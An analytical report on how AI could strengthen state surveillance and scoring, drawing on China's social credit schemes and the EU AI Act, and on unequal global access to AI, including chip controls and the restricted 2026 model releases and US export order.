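Amodei writes in his essay that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the US Constitution, an example of the gap in the law that he also raised with the Pentagon. People have had some protection because nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. American agencies have also bought location data from private brokers, though they might have needed a warrant to demand it from a phone company. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but it did not become law in that Congress.

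Amodei wants stronger civil liberties laws and possibly a constitutional amendment. He would ban mass surveillance of a country's own people but allow democracies to use AI against foreign autocracies. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, since people talk across borders and the same software can analyze both sides of a conversation. The Decoder reported that critics of his essay pointed to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. A month after the essay appeared, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which suggests that Amodei was serious about at least the ban on domestic surveillance.

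The European Union has put stricter limits into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places, but the Act exempts national security, so it doesn't cover the agencies most likely to read messages in bulk.

Courts can enforce such limits if officials obey their rulings. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that US officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for arrest and deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. By then some of those targeted had spent weeks or months in detention. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a lone protester whom Moscow police had apparently found with facial recognition. Russia had left the court's system the year before, so the court could do little to make it comply.

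End-to-end encryption protects people even from a government that ignores judges. Only the sender's and receiver's devices can read an encrypted message, so a copy taken from the network is useless to a language model. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts encrypted messages among the tools that help people resist authority. But an app on the phone can read a message before the phone encrypts it, as in Xinjiang. Governments can also pressure the companies that provide encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after a reported secret order to give the government access.

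If encryption remains unbroken, the $7.30 estimate is far too low, since the government would have to break into each phone separately. Amodei expects powerful AI to make that easier, but companies could use the same AI to fix the phones' security flaws first.

### Enforcement and organised opposition

The Stasi's failure is a reason to doubt that surveillance alone can keep a regime in power. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The government had plenty of warning and thousands of armed men nearby, but local leaders did not order an attack, and the Soviet Union would not send troops to save the regime. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The government could have used a language model to learn more about the marchers, but that would not have made anyone willing to shoot them.

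AI would therefore have to replace some of those armed men, as in the coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe, or the regime would need punishments that require fewer people. A government can punish someone remotely by cancelling a passport or freezing a bank account. In February 2022, Canada used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts during protests by truck drivers. A federal judge ruled that the government had not been justified in using those powers, but the ruling came almost two years later, too late to help anyone who couldn't pay rent while their account was frozen.

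Opponents have also organised under heavy surveillance. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Police used phone data to trace people who had been at the protests, but the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks. The protests spread quickly because people already had the same grievance and could see others acting on it, so there was little planning for the police to intercept. This fits the finding by Beraja and colleagues that police AI weakened unrest without ending it.

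Better AI might detect anger before anyone acts on it. But people who know that an AI reads their messages stop writing what they think, so the AI has less to learn from. Amodei believes that AI could infer disagreement that people never express. He offers no test of this, and the method would be least reliable on people who have learned to sound loyal.

### Rival centres of power

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the first step of the argument because he thinks breakthroughs in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If he is right, no single regime is likely to use AI to rule the world. That is much less reassuring for people who already live under an autocracy, because the spread of AI also gives their government the means to read their messages.

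Amodei similarly argues that in a world with several equally strong powers, each could repress its own population even if none could defeat the others, and people without powerful AI of their own would find it very difficult to resist. He therefore wants democracies to stay ahead and to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. Ending those sales might slow the Chinese government's most ambitious projects, but the government would keep the facial-recognition systems it already has, and running a model that reads text takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

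Rivals could still prevent a regime from becoming permanent. Caplan argues that a surveillance state surrounded by free countries would keep producing leaders who could see that life was better elsewhere. AI might weaken this effect by helping the state catch up economically, and the innovation that Beraja and colleagues found among police suppliers is a small sign that repression and technical progress can go together. 80,000 Hours also worries that better lie detection would let a regime remove anyone who did not truly believe in it, including possible reformers at the top, though no lie detector is that reliable yet. Its later profile, *Stable totalitarianism*, calls eliminating outside competition, internal resistance and social change "a tall order", and notes that no past regime has come close.

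### Strengthening an autocracy or creating one

China's government already controls its police, courts and telephone networks, so AI would strengthen that control just by making surveillance cheaper or more thorough. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious danger for this reason, and thinks an AI-enabled totalitarian state may even be the default outcome in China. The word "totalitarian" goes beyond the evidence so far, but the purchasing records and the tools that OpenAI found both support the narrower claim that AI can strengthen the party's control.

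Leaders would have to do more to create a surveillance order in a democracy. They would have to obtain people's messages, change or get around the law, ignore the courts, find people or machines to punish opponents, and survive the next election. AI helps most with reading messages and least with surviving the election, although propaganda could make that easier too. Amodei ranks democracies second among the threats because AI tools need so few operators that leaders might get around the safeguards that have kept soldiers and spies from turning on their own people. He ranks AI companies below governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and could not legally build much of what they would need.

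A democracy could also build most of a surveillance system for good reasons, and a later government would inherit it. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion as part of ordinary administration. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used those records to find Jews, and the Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the country. A modern government might collect messages to catch terrorists, with warrants and honest supervisors, and then lose an election to someone who dismissed the supervisors. Laws requiring agencies to delete what they collect would limit how many old messages the new leader could search, but cheap AI would make it easier to start again with new ones.

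## What China's social credit systems show about scoring and control

A government that could read everyone's messages would still have to act on what it learned. It could arrest people, or it could give each of them a score and make life easier for those with high scores. China's "social credit" covers several schemes that use blacklists, credit records or local point scores to make people and companies obey the law and keep their promises. It does not give everyone a score, as many people believe, though some cities tried to score their residents' behaviour using ordinary software and many clerks. Their experience helps show which obstacles to such scoring AGI could remove and which depend on politics.

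### The Sesame Credit video

Extra Credits, a YouTube channel about game design, released a video on 16 December 2015 about a Chinese scoring scheme called Sesame Credit, according to the episode listing in TheTVDB's *Propaganda Games* (2018). In a transcript on VoiceTube, the presenter claims that China had "gamified being an obedient citizen". Gamification is the use of points, levels and rewards to steer behaviour outside games.

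Boing Boing's *Gamified compliance* repeated the story the next day. TheBlaze's *China Reportedly Set to 'Gamify' Obedience to the Government* also repeated it, and said the video had more than half a million views a week after it came out. The Economist ran headlines about a "digital totalitarian state" in 2016, according to *The Global Age of Algorithm*. Some scholars held a similar view. In 2018, *Constructing a Data-Driven Society* described social credit as on track to cover 1.4 billion citizens by 2020.

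The presenter asked viewers in China to point out any misunderstanding, adding "I would love to be wrong about it". The table compares the video's claims, most of which were wrong, with the record. It draws mainly on The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* and *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German research institute MERICS.

| Claim in the video | Record |
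|---|---|
| Tencent and Alibaba ran Sesame Credit in partnership with the government | Alibaba's financial arm, Ant Financial, ran it as a commercial product; Tencent was a competitor |
| Pictures of Tiananmen Square lowered a score, and links to state news raised it | No good evidence |
| Work shoes raised a score, and imported anime lowered it | The score used shopping data, but to estimate whether people would repay loans |
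| High scorers got loans and travel papers more easily | Largely true, as commercial perks |
| Friends with low scores pulled a score down | True, but friends' scores counted for only 5 per cent |
| The scheme would become compulsory in 2020, perhaps with slower internet for low scorers | It is still voluntary |

Ant Financial launched Sesame Credit in 2015 because most Chinese people had no credit card and little record of borrowing. The service used their shopping habits to produce a score between 350 and 950. One executive suggested that someone who bought nappies might be more trustworthy than someone who bought beer, and that playing online games could lower a score. The scoring was intrusive and moralising, but it didn't measure loyalty to the Communist Party.

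Friends mattered much less than the video implied, and few people would drop a friend to raise their score. If friends' 5 per cent weighting applied to the whole 600-point range, they could change a score by at most 30 points, and only if all of them went from the worst possible score to the best.

The state also obstructed Sesame Credit when China's central bank refused to give it an official credit licence in 2017. Alibaba was using Sesame Credit to judge people's credit while also lending to them, handling their payments and running the marketplace where they shopped, and the scheme rewarded them for shopping there.

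The 2020 date came from a separate government plan for social credit, published in 2014 and due to end in 2020. According to MERICS, that plan never included a single score for every citizen. Yet the old claims were still circulating in December 2025, when the Vietnamese news site Soha reported in *Được khen trên bảng LED hay bị cấm lên tàu cao tốc* that China slows down the internet for people on its blacklists.

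### Four kinds of social credit

SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University, divides the schemes into four kinds:

- blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the law
- financial credit records, which a government-run system compiles for lenders
- commercial scores such as Sesame Credit
- city point schemes, which reward and penalise everyday behaviour.

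Only the city schemes look much like the popular picture of social credit, and 19 of China's roughly 330 cities had one. The rest is mainly about business. It grew out of problems such as counterfeit goods and unpaid debts, and MERICS found that companies were the main target.

The government is still building a national grading system for companies. *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (Backer, 2026) translates a March 2026 State Council plan to grade companies, but not citizens, from A to D. Under the plan, ministries must also clear up unauthorised local ratings of companies by the end of 2026.

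Social credit can ruin someone even without an overall score. *Rule of Trust*, by Chen, Lin and Liu, also rejects the media's account, but it describes a system in which agencies gather and share information, label people as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and impose joint punishments, so that a violation in one area can have consequences in another. For example, according to GLOBALCIT, being blacklisted by a food regulator for selling tainted food can affect an application to run a securities business.

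### Meritown

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied one city's scheme in detail from 2019 to 2022. They call the city, which has about a million people, "Meritown" to keep it anonymous. Its scheme was considered a national model, but according to SCCEI it covered a wider range of behaviour than any other in China, so it is closer to an extreme case than a typical one.

Every adult started with 1,000 points, which put them in level A, one of eight levels from AAA to D. Rules issued in 2019 listed 124 ways to gain points and 265 ways to lose them. The traffic police and banks supplied some of the data, while village and neighbourhood committee staff reported things like how people disposed of their rubbish. People in level AAA got discounts on their heating bills, and police monitored those in level D.

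| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping with Covid disease control | +100 |
| Doing 300 hours of volunteer work | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a public school | −20 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |

Adding points for different kinds of conduct into one score produces strange results. A man who beat his wife lost no more points than an honest manager whose company failed, and he could restore his score with 300 hours of volunteering. The scoring rules made no allowance for intent or circumstances, which a court would consider.

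Meritown also came closest to scoring obedience. It had 71 severe offences that immediately lowered a person's level. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, took someone from AAA to B. Political offences were the largest group, at 25 per cent, and two-thirds of these involved petitioning, or taking a grievance to the authorities. Petitioning is legal, but local officials often discourage it. The video was wrong about Sesame Credit, but the fear expressed in it, of a government that marks people down for complaining, was accurate in Meritown.

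About a third of the offences were not covered by existing laws or regulations. This let local officials add rules quickly when priorities changed, as they did during the pandemic.

The scheme also treated people unequally. Rural residents were the subject of 28 per cent of the penalties but only 6 per cent of the reward opportunities. For urban residents, the figures were 12 and 48 per cent. Government employees had more ways to earn points than other people but were supervised more closely. They could lose points for playing cards at work, and public servants had to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion. This fits Robin Hanson's argument that a regime has to watch its own officials most closely.

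### The retreat from compulsory scoring

Chinese lawyers objected that "credit" should concern debts and compliance with the law, and that officials were stretching it to cover trivial behaviour such as eating on the subway. In July 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, told local governments that they could use scores to reward people but not to punish them. Meritown's penalty for not wearing a mask came after that order, so not all local governments obeyed immediately.

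At the end of 2020, the central government limited blacklists to serious violations of the law and threatened to abolish local pilots that broke the rules. Most local pilots then ended or faded away, according to The China Story. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong Province known for its compulsory scores, made its scheme voluntary and cut the list of behaviours it covered. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

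Schemes that offered only rewards attracted few people. MERICS reports that about 15 per cent of residents activated an account in Hangzhou, 5 per cent in Xiamen and 1.5 per cent in Wuhu, and that even fewer used their accounts regularly. It compares these schemes to airline loyalty programmes.

The commission published a draft social credit law in late 2022, but the draft did not define "credit" or any concrete goal. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. China's legislature then left it out of all three lists of bills in its 2026 plan, the NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), and did not add it when it revised the plan in April. The legislature can add bills during the year, but it evidently did not consider this one urgent.

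The courts' blacklist has lasted much better. It covers people who have not obeyed a court order, usually to pay a debt. When The China Story described it, it had about nine million names, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the population. Those on it may be unable to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Soha reports that by the end of 2018 the government had blocked more than 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy high-speed rail tickets. One person may account for many of these attempts.

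The penalties can be far out of proportion to the offense. Courts have blacklisted companies over fines of 500 yuan, about $70, and stopped their executives from flying or leaving the country. Some public schools have refused to admit children whose parents were on the list. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had switched to teaching in Mandarin. The list has a clearer purpose than Meritown's scores, but officials can still threaten to blacklist people who owe nothing.

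### What Chinese people think of social credit

The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 and found that about 80 per cent approved of social credit systems and 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was higher among people who were older, richer or better educated. One reason may be that many knew social credit as a commercial service that let them rent a bicycle or book a hotel without a deposit. Few realised that they were part of a government scheme.

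People in an autocracy may also hesitate to criticise the government in a survey, and an online sample leaves out many of the rural residents whom Meritown treated worst. In a later experiment with Chinese university students, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao found that telling participants the government could use social credit for repression reduced their support for it. This suggests that some of the approval came from people not knowing about that use.

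People can approve of the general idea of social credit and still fear how officials apply it. In a China Youth Daily survey reported by MERICS, 83.9 per cent of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it. Soha describes how a court penalised a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, for dating an apology 1 April, which it took as a sign of insincerity. He could not buy plane tickets or get a credit card, but he still supported punishing dishonest people.

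### What AGI could remove

Scattered data, dependence on human scorers, the lack of an agreed purpose, legal objections and public indifference all held scoring back. MERICS found that officials often worked with little more than Excel spreadsheets and the messaging app WeChat. *Tyranny of City Brain*, a study of Chinese surveillance, similarly notes that cameras are much less useful if nobody can monitor the footage live. AGI could largely remove the need for human scorers. A language model could read the messages of all of Meritown's million residents for $7.3 million a year, or about $7.30 per person.

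An AI that scores citizens can't deduct points for a family quarrel that nobody recorded, and even China's model cities collected at most one or two pieces of genuine credit data per person. But China's police run separate and much more invasive surveillance systems, and AI would make social credit scoring far more dangerous if the government connected it to those systems.

Scattered data is partly a technical problem. AGI could match names and convert incompatible files, but it couldn't make a ministry hand over records it wanted to keep. When MERICS looked at several specialised blacklists, only 10 to 25 per cent of their records had reached the central database. But during the pandemic, regions whose health codes were initially incompatible quickly connected them. Agencies evidently share data when their leaders want it badly enough, so a firm order would help more than better software.

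Social credit's lack of an agreed purpose is almost entirely a political problem. When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what social credit was, the officials asked them the same question. An AGI could draft definitions, but somebody would still have to choose one and make 47 institutions accept it. A ruler with unchecked power could do both, so in this respect concentration of power is a greater danger than the technology.

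The force of legal objections also depends on politics. In 2021 China revised its law on administrative penalties to require human review of evidence collected by machines. The government could repeal that rule without AGI, but so far it has had reasons to listen to its lawyers, including fear of a public backlash. A ruler who depended less on people's co-operation would have fewer such reasons.

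People could ignore the city schemes because the rewards were small. That might change if AGI replaced most paid work and people lived on payments from the state, because they could then lose their income over a low score. Amodei tentatively suggested having AI distribute resources. That would be a scoring system of this kind, even if its creators meant well. The danger depends on AGI replacing most jobs, which is far from certain, and on the state attaching conditions to its payments.

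### Scoring people for what they might do

AI could also let officials penalise people before they do anything wrong. In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, warned that AI could turn social rating into behavioural surveillance, according to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns*. A state-backed project funded his study. An algorithm might combine data on someone's finances, social connections and online activity, classify them as a risk, and subject them to extra checks without their ever learning why. Lin also sees benefits, citing a platform in Anhui province that finds people on low incomes so that officials can offer them help.

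Some Chinese institutions have already proposed predictive tools. In August 2025 Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's models in a system that would forecast "social governance incidents" from people's personality traits and long-term emotional states, according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). AsiaNews (2026) reports that other patents treat prolonged unemployment, homelessness or staying at home for more than seven days as signs of danger. A university in Chongqing designed a system specifically to monitor petitioners, a group that Meritown penalised.

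Patents are proposals, and many never become working systems. *Учёные предупредили, что ИИ может превратить социальный рейтинг Китая в систему слежки* (2026), reporting on Lin's study, also notes that there is no evidence that China plans a national AI score. These tools are still a concern because they would not need one. A police station could use a prediction about a petitioner without scoring everyone else in the city. *From Datafication to Data State* predicts a broader change, in which social credit connects with other big-data programmes and the state's records of people come to matter more than the people themselves. The failure to share data makes that outcome look distant, but a determined leadership could overcome this obstacle more quickly than any other.

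### Do points work better than penalties?

The Extra Credits video also made an argument about control, which could be right even though the video's facts were wrong. The presenter said that prisons and censorship are expensive and make people resentful, while rewards and social pressure cost almost nothing and can feel like a game. The example was World of Warcraft, an online game whose developer, Blizzard, at first slowed the progress of people who played for too long. Players hated this. Blizzard then kept the same rates but called the slower one normal and the faster one a bonus for being rested, and players loved it.

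The incentives people like may differ from those that change their behaviour. In an experiment in schools near Chicago, Roland Fryer and colleagues promised some teachers a bonus if their pupils did well. They gave others the money at the start of the year and said they would take it back if the pupils did badly. Maths scores rose under the second arrangement, while the promised bonus had little effect. A government that wanted to be popular might therefore offer rewards, while one that cared mainly about compliance might threaten to take something away.

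China's experience also suggests that penalties influence people more than rewards do. Few people joined the reward-only schemes, while the courts credit their blacklist with recovering billions from people who had refused to pay. The comparison is rough, since a ban on flying is a much bigger incentive than a minor discount. A large enough reward might work as well, but losing it would then effectively be a penalty.

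Points can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to discourage. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that lateness roughly doubled when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra time. Meritown's rules could have the same effect if someone came to think they could abuse a relative and make up for it with 300 hours of volunteering.

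The evidence for social pressure is stronger. Before a 2006 election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter listing whether they and their neighbours had voted in past elections, and promising an updated list afterwards. Turnout was about 38 per cent in those households, compared with 30 per cent among people who got no letter. The letters were cheap and carried no threat of punishment. But most people already think they should vote, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether neighbours would enforce a rule they disliked.

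Yanhua Deng and Kevin O'Brien describe how local governments in China send protesters' relatives and friends to persuade them to stop, and punish those who fail. This sometimes works when the ties are close. It mostly failed during a 2005 environmental protest in Zhejiang, because many of the people sent had weak ties to the protesters and little fear of punishment. AI could identify a protester's closest friends more accurately, but it couldn't make those friends believe in the government's cause.

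### The European ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers governments and companies that use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

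A bank may therefore still use AI to judge borrowers by whether they have repaid earlier loans, but it could not reject them because an AI gave them a low score for quarrelling with their neighbours. A separate clause bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. This ban would cover some of the uses in the Chinese patents.

Rewards are harder to classify. If AAA residents get cheaper heating, everyone else pays more than they do, but a city could argue that it has treated nobody badly. The Act also exempts national security, so an intelligence agency could keep a score that a housing office could not. The ban applies only to AI systems, so stopping a city that ran Meritown's 389 rules with clerks and spreadsheets would mean using other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

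## Which countries and populations get access

The European Union can keep an AI system out of its market, but it can't make a foreign developer offer one there. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, Europeans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though EU regulators kept all their powers under the AI Act.

A country can benefit from AI by using the systems or earning income from them, and it can also have a say in decisions about them. In June the EU had a say but could not use the systems. Norway's state investment fund owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, so Norwegians still earned income from AI while they waited for Fable 5 to return. The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of AI use in the world, but it needs American permission to import the best chips. Benefit sharing means giving people outside the company or country that develops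 AI a share of its use or income, but not necessarily a say over a release.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft publishes regular estimates of how many working-age people use AI. The table combines figures from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) with world and South African figures from the same project, as reported by IT-Online. The "Global North" is roughly the world's richer countries, and the "Global South" is the rest.

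| Share of working-age people using AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 21.1% | 23.1% |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points. The North's rate remained just under 1.8 times the South's, so use in the South is growing almost as fast in proportion, but from a lower base. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap widens sharply in countries where output per person is below $20,000 a year, and use is under 10 per cent in some of the least developed countries.

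The United States has most of the leading AI developers, but it ranked only 21st in AI use, at 31.3 per cent, while the UAE reached 70.1 per cent.

These figures are rough. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft starts with anonymised data from its own products in 147 economies, then adjusts for people who have no computer or who use AI on a phone. The adjustment matters most in poor countries, where a phone is often the only computer people own. The measure also counts both a student with a free chatbot and a bank with a frontier model simply as users.

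AI computing power is much more geographically concentrated than AI use. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China had 15 per cent, though the survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips. Oxford University researchers, whose work The New York Times reported in June 2025, found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. People elsewhere can still use AI over the internet, but only while a foreign company and its government allow it.

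### Electricity, price and language

Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026) cites International Energy Agency data that almost 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2025. It also describes internet connections in sub-Saharan Africa that cost more than a quarter of a month's salary, though prices vary widely across the region. People who can't afford a connection get little use from a chatbot, even if it is free.

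Subscriptions take a far larger share of income in poor countries. In 2025 the World Bank classed a country as low-income if its average income was $1,135 a year or less. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is at least 21 per cent of the average income in such a country, compared with about 0.3 per cent in the United States. Developers can charge less in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, then about $4.60, and later gave it to new subscribers there free for a year.

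Using a model can also cost more in some languages than in others. Developers usually charge businesses by the token, and models split text in some languages into many more tokens than the same text in English. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. At that extreme, a task that costs $2 in English would cost $30 in the other language. Newer models have reduced the difference for many languages.

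Microsoft reports that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for training. South Korea, Thailand and Japan had some of the largest increases in use in early 2026, which Microsoft attributes partly to models getting better at Asian languages. All three already had good internet access, so better support for Chichewa might increase use less in Malawi.

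National averages also hide large gaps within countries. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 85 per cent of people in cities used the internet in 2025 but only 58 per cent of people in rural areas. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 52 per cent of adults with a postgraduate degree had tried ChatGPT, compared with 18 per cent of those with a high school education or less. Some gaps close quickly. OpenAI and outside economists reported that the share of ChatGPT users with typically female names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to just over half by mid-2025.

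### Country lists and chip controls

AI companies publish lists of the places where they offer their products, and people elsewhere may lack access even if they have electricity, money and a good connection. Until September 2026, anyone who opened Claude in the Democratic Republic of Congo saw a page saying that it was not available there. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party*, describes how Congolese users got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The country's digital ministry then announced that Claude had become available after official outreach to Anthropic. Neither side explained what the ministry had asked for or what had changed, so Congolese users don't know what might cause them to lose access again.

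AI companies have also blocked access deliberately. OpenAI cut off access from China to its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operated. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude while other firms there kept it.

Governments also control who can buy advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced ones to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a global rule that would have let about 18 close allies buy freely, capped sales to most other countries and barred sales to about two dozen. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and made separate deals instead. In November 2025 it approved the sale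 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia. The next month Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue.

Many of the countries capped by the Biden rule disliked it, but they could read it and know what to expect. Separate deals favour governments with something to offer. The Gulf states can promise investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which a poor country such as Malawi can't match.

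### The restricted releases of 2026

A developer can also withhold a model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos Preview. It admitted about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their own systems. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

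Anthropic chose organisations whose software is so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a few invitations, but it favours large organisations over vulnerable ones. An attack that emptied every account at a Malawian bank would affect far fewer than 100 million people. The bank would still benefit when Microsoft repaired Windows, but the invited organisations would not repair software that only the bank used.

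Anthropic did not publish a list of the countries. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, drawing on the Financial Times, names 14: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight in western Europe. All but India are high-income countries, and none of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America.

Anthropic required new partners to meet its security requirements before using its Mythos model, so an invitation did not guarantee access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of Indian organisations had gained access. Days later, The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reported that Anthropic had yet to share the model with any Indian organisations. Both may be accurate accounts of the same invitations.

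The US government became the main gatekeeper with its order of 12 June. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for access by any "foreign person" anywhere, including a Canadian working in San Francisco, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says the department's treatment of model access as an export is novel. One of the two laws the department used concerns technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign nationality.

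The order did not mention Mythos Preview by name, so some early partners kept access to it. They included Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Anthropic had also invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join, but then told it that access was no longer possible, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. ENISA helps protect 27 countries, so it was a strong candidate by Anthropic's own standard.

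Americans also got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reported that these partners were American organisations. A French engineer could then use Mythos 5 at an approved company in Texas but not at home in Lyon. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

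Developers restricted their models again in the autumn. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Ordinary customers were to get the same model with safeguards that made it refuse advanced hacking requests. This restriction is narrower than Anthropic's, because a hospital in Peru can use Astra for everything else, but OpenAI still decides who counts as a trustworthy defender. Google also limited access at first to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

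### How excluded countries responded

The European Commission first asked that emergency controls not discriminate against partners, as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

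Others wanted Europe to build its own systems. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, said that Europe could not remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a foreign power can disconnect a dependent nation overnight. Antena 3 reports these reactions in *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. On 7 July the European Commission published a plan on AI and cybersecurity. In it, the Commission acknowledges that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who gets them (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

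Researchers disagree about whether Europe can catch up. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok calls for a joint effort like the one that created the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replies that Europe can't compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. His plan is cheaper and faster, but no contract with Anthropic would have overridden Lutnick's order. The plan also depends on a credible trade threat, so it would suit the EU better than Ghana.

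Many European businesses have been less worried than their politicians. A researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* says most still put performance ahead of sovereignty. That is reasonable for one company, which can switch suppliers, but it leaves Europe dependent on the same few suppliers.

Canada's government gained access to Mythos Preview through its national cybersecurity agency in June, while it was also preparing a strategy that reportedly included an alliance of countries with independent AI, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.

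African governments had less to bargain with. Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* points out that they learned of the order from the news, and that nobody outside the United States had any warning or means of appeal. Few institutions were harmed, because Fable 5 had been public for barely a week. One exception was the company of Dewald van Staden, a South African developer who had just moved some of its AI agents to Fable. In TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*, he says he found on Sunday morning that all 275 had stopped working. He compares the order to the Covid-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought up vaccines and African countries had to wait.

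South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has said that the country will not align itself with either the United States or China on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI*). Having two suppliers gives South Africa some protection if one cuts it off, but the country still has no say in what either supplier builds.

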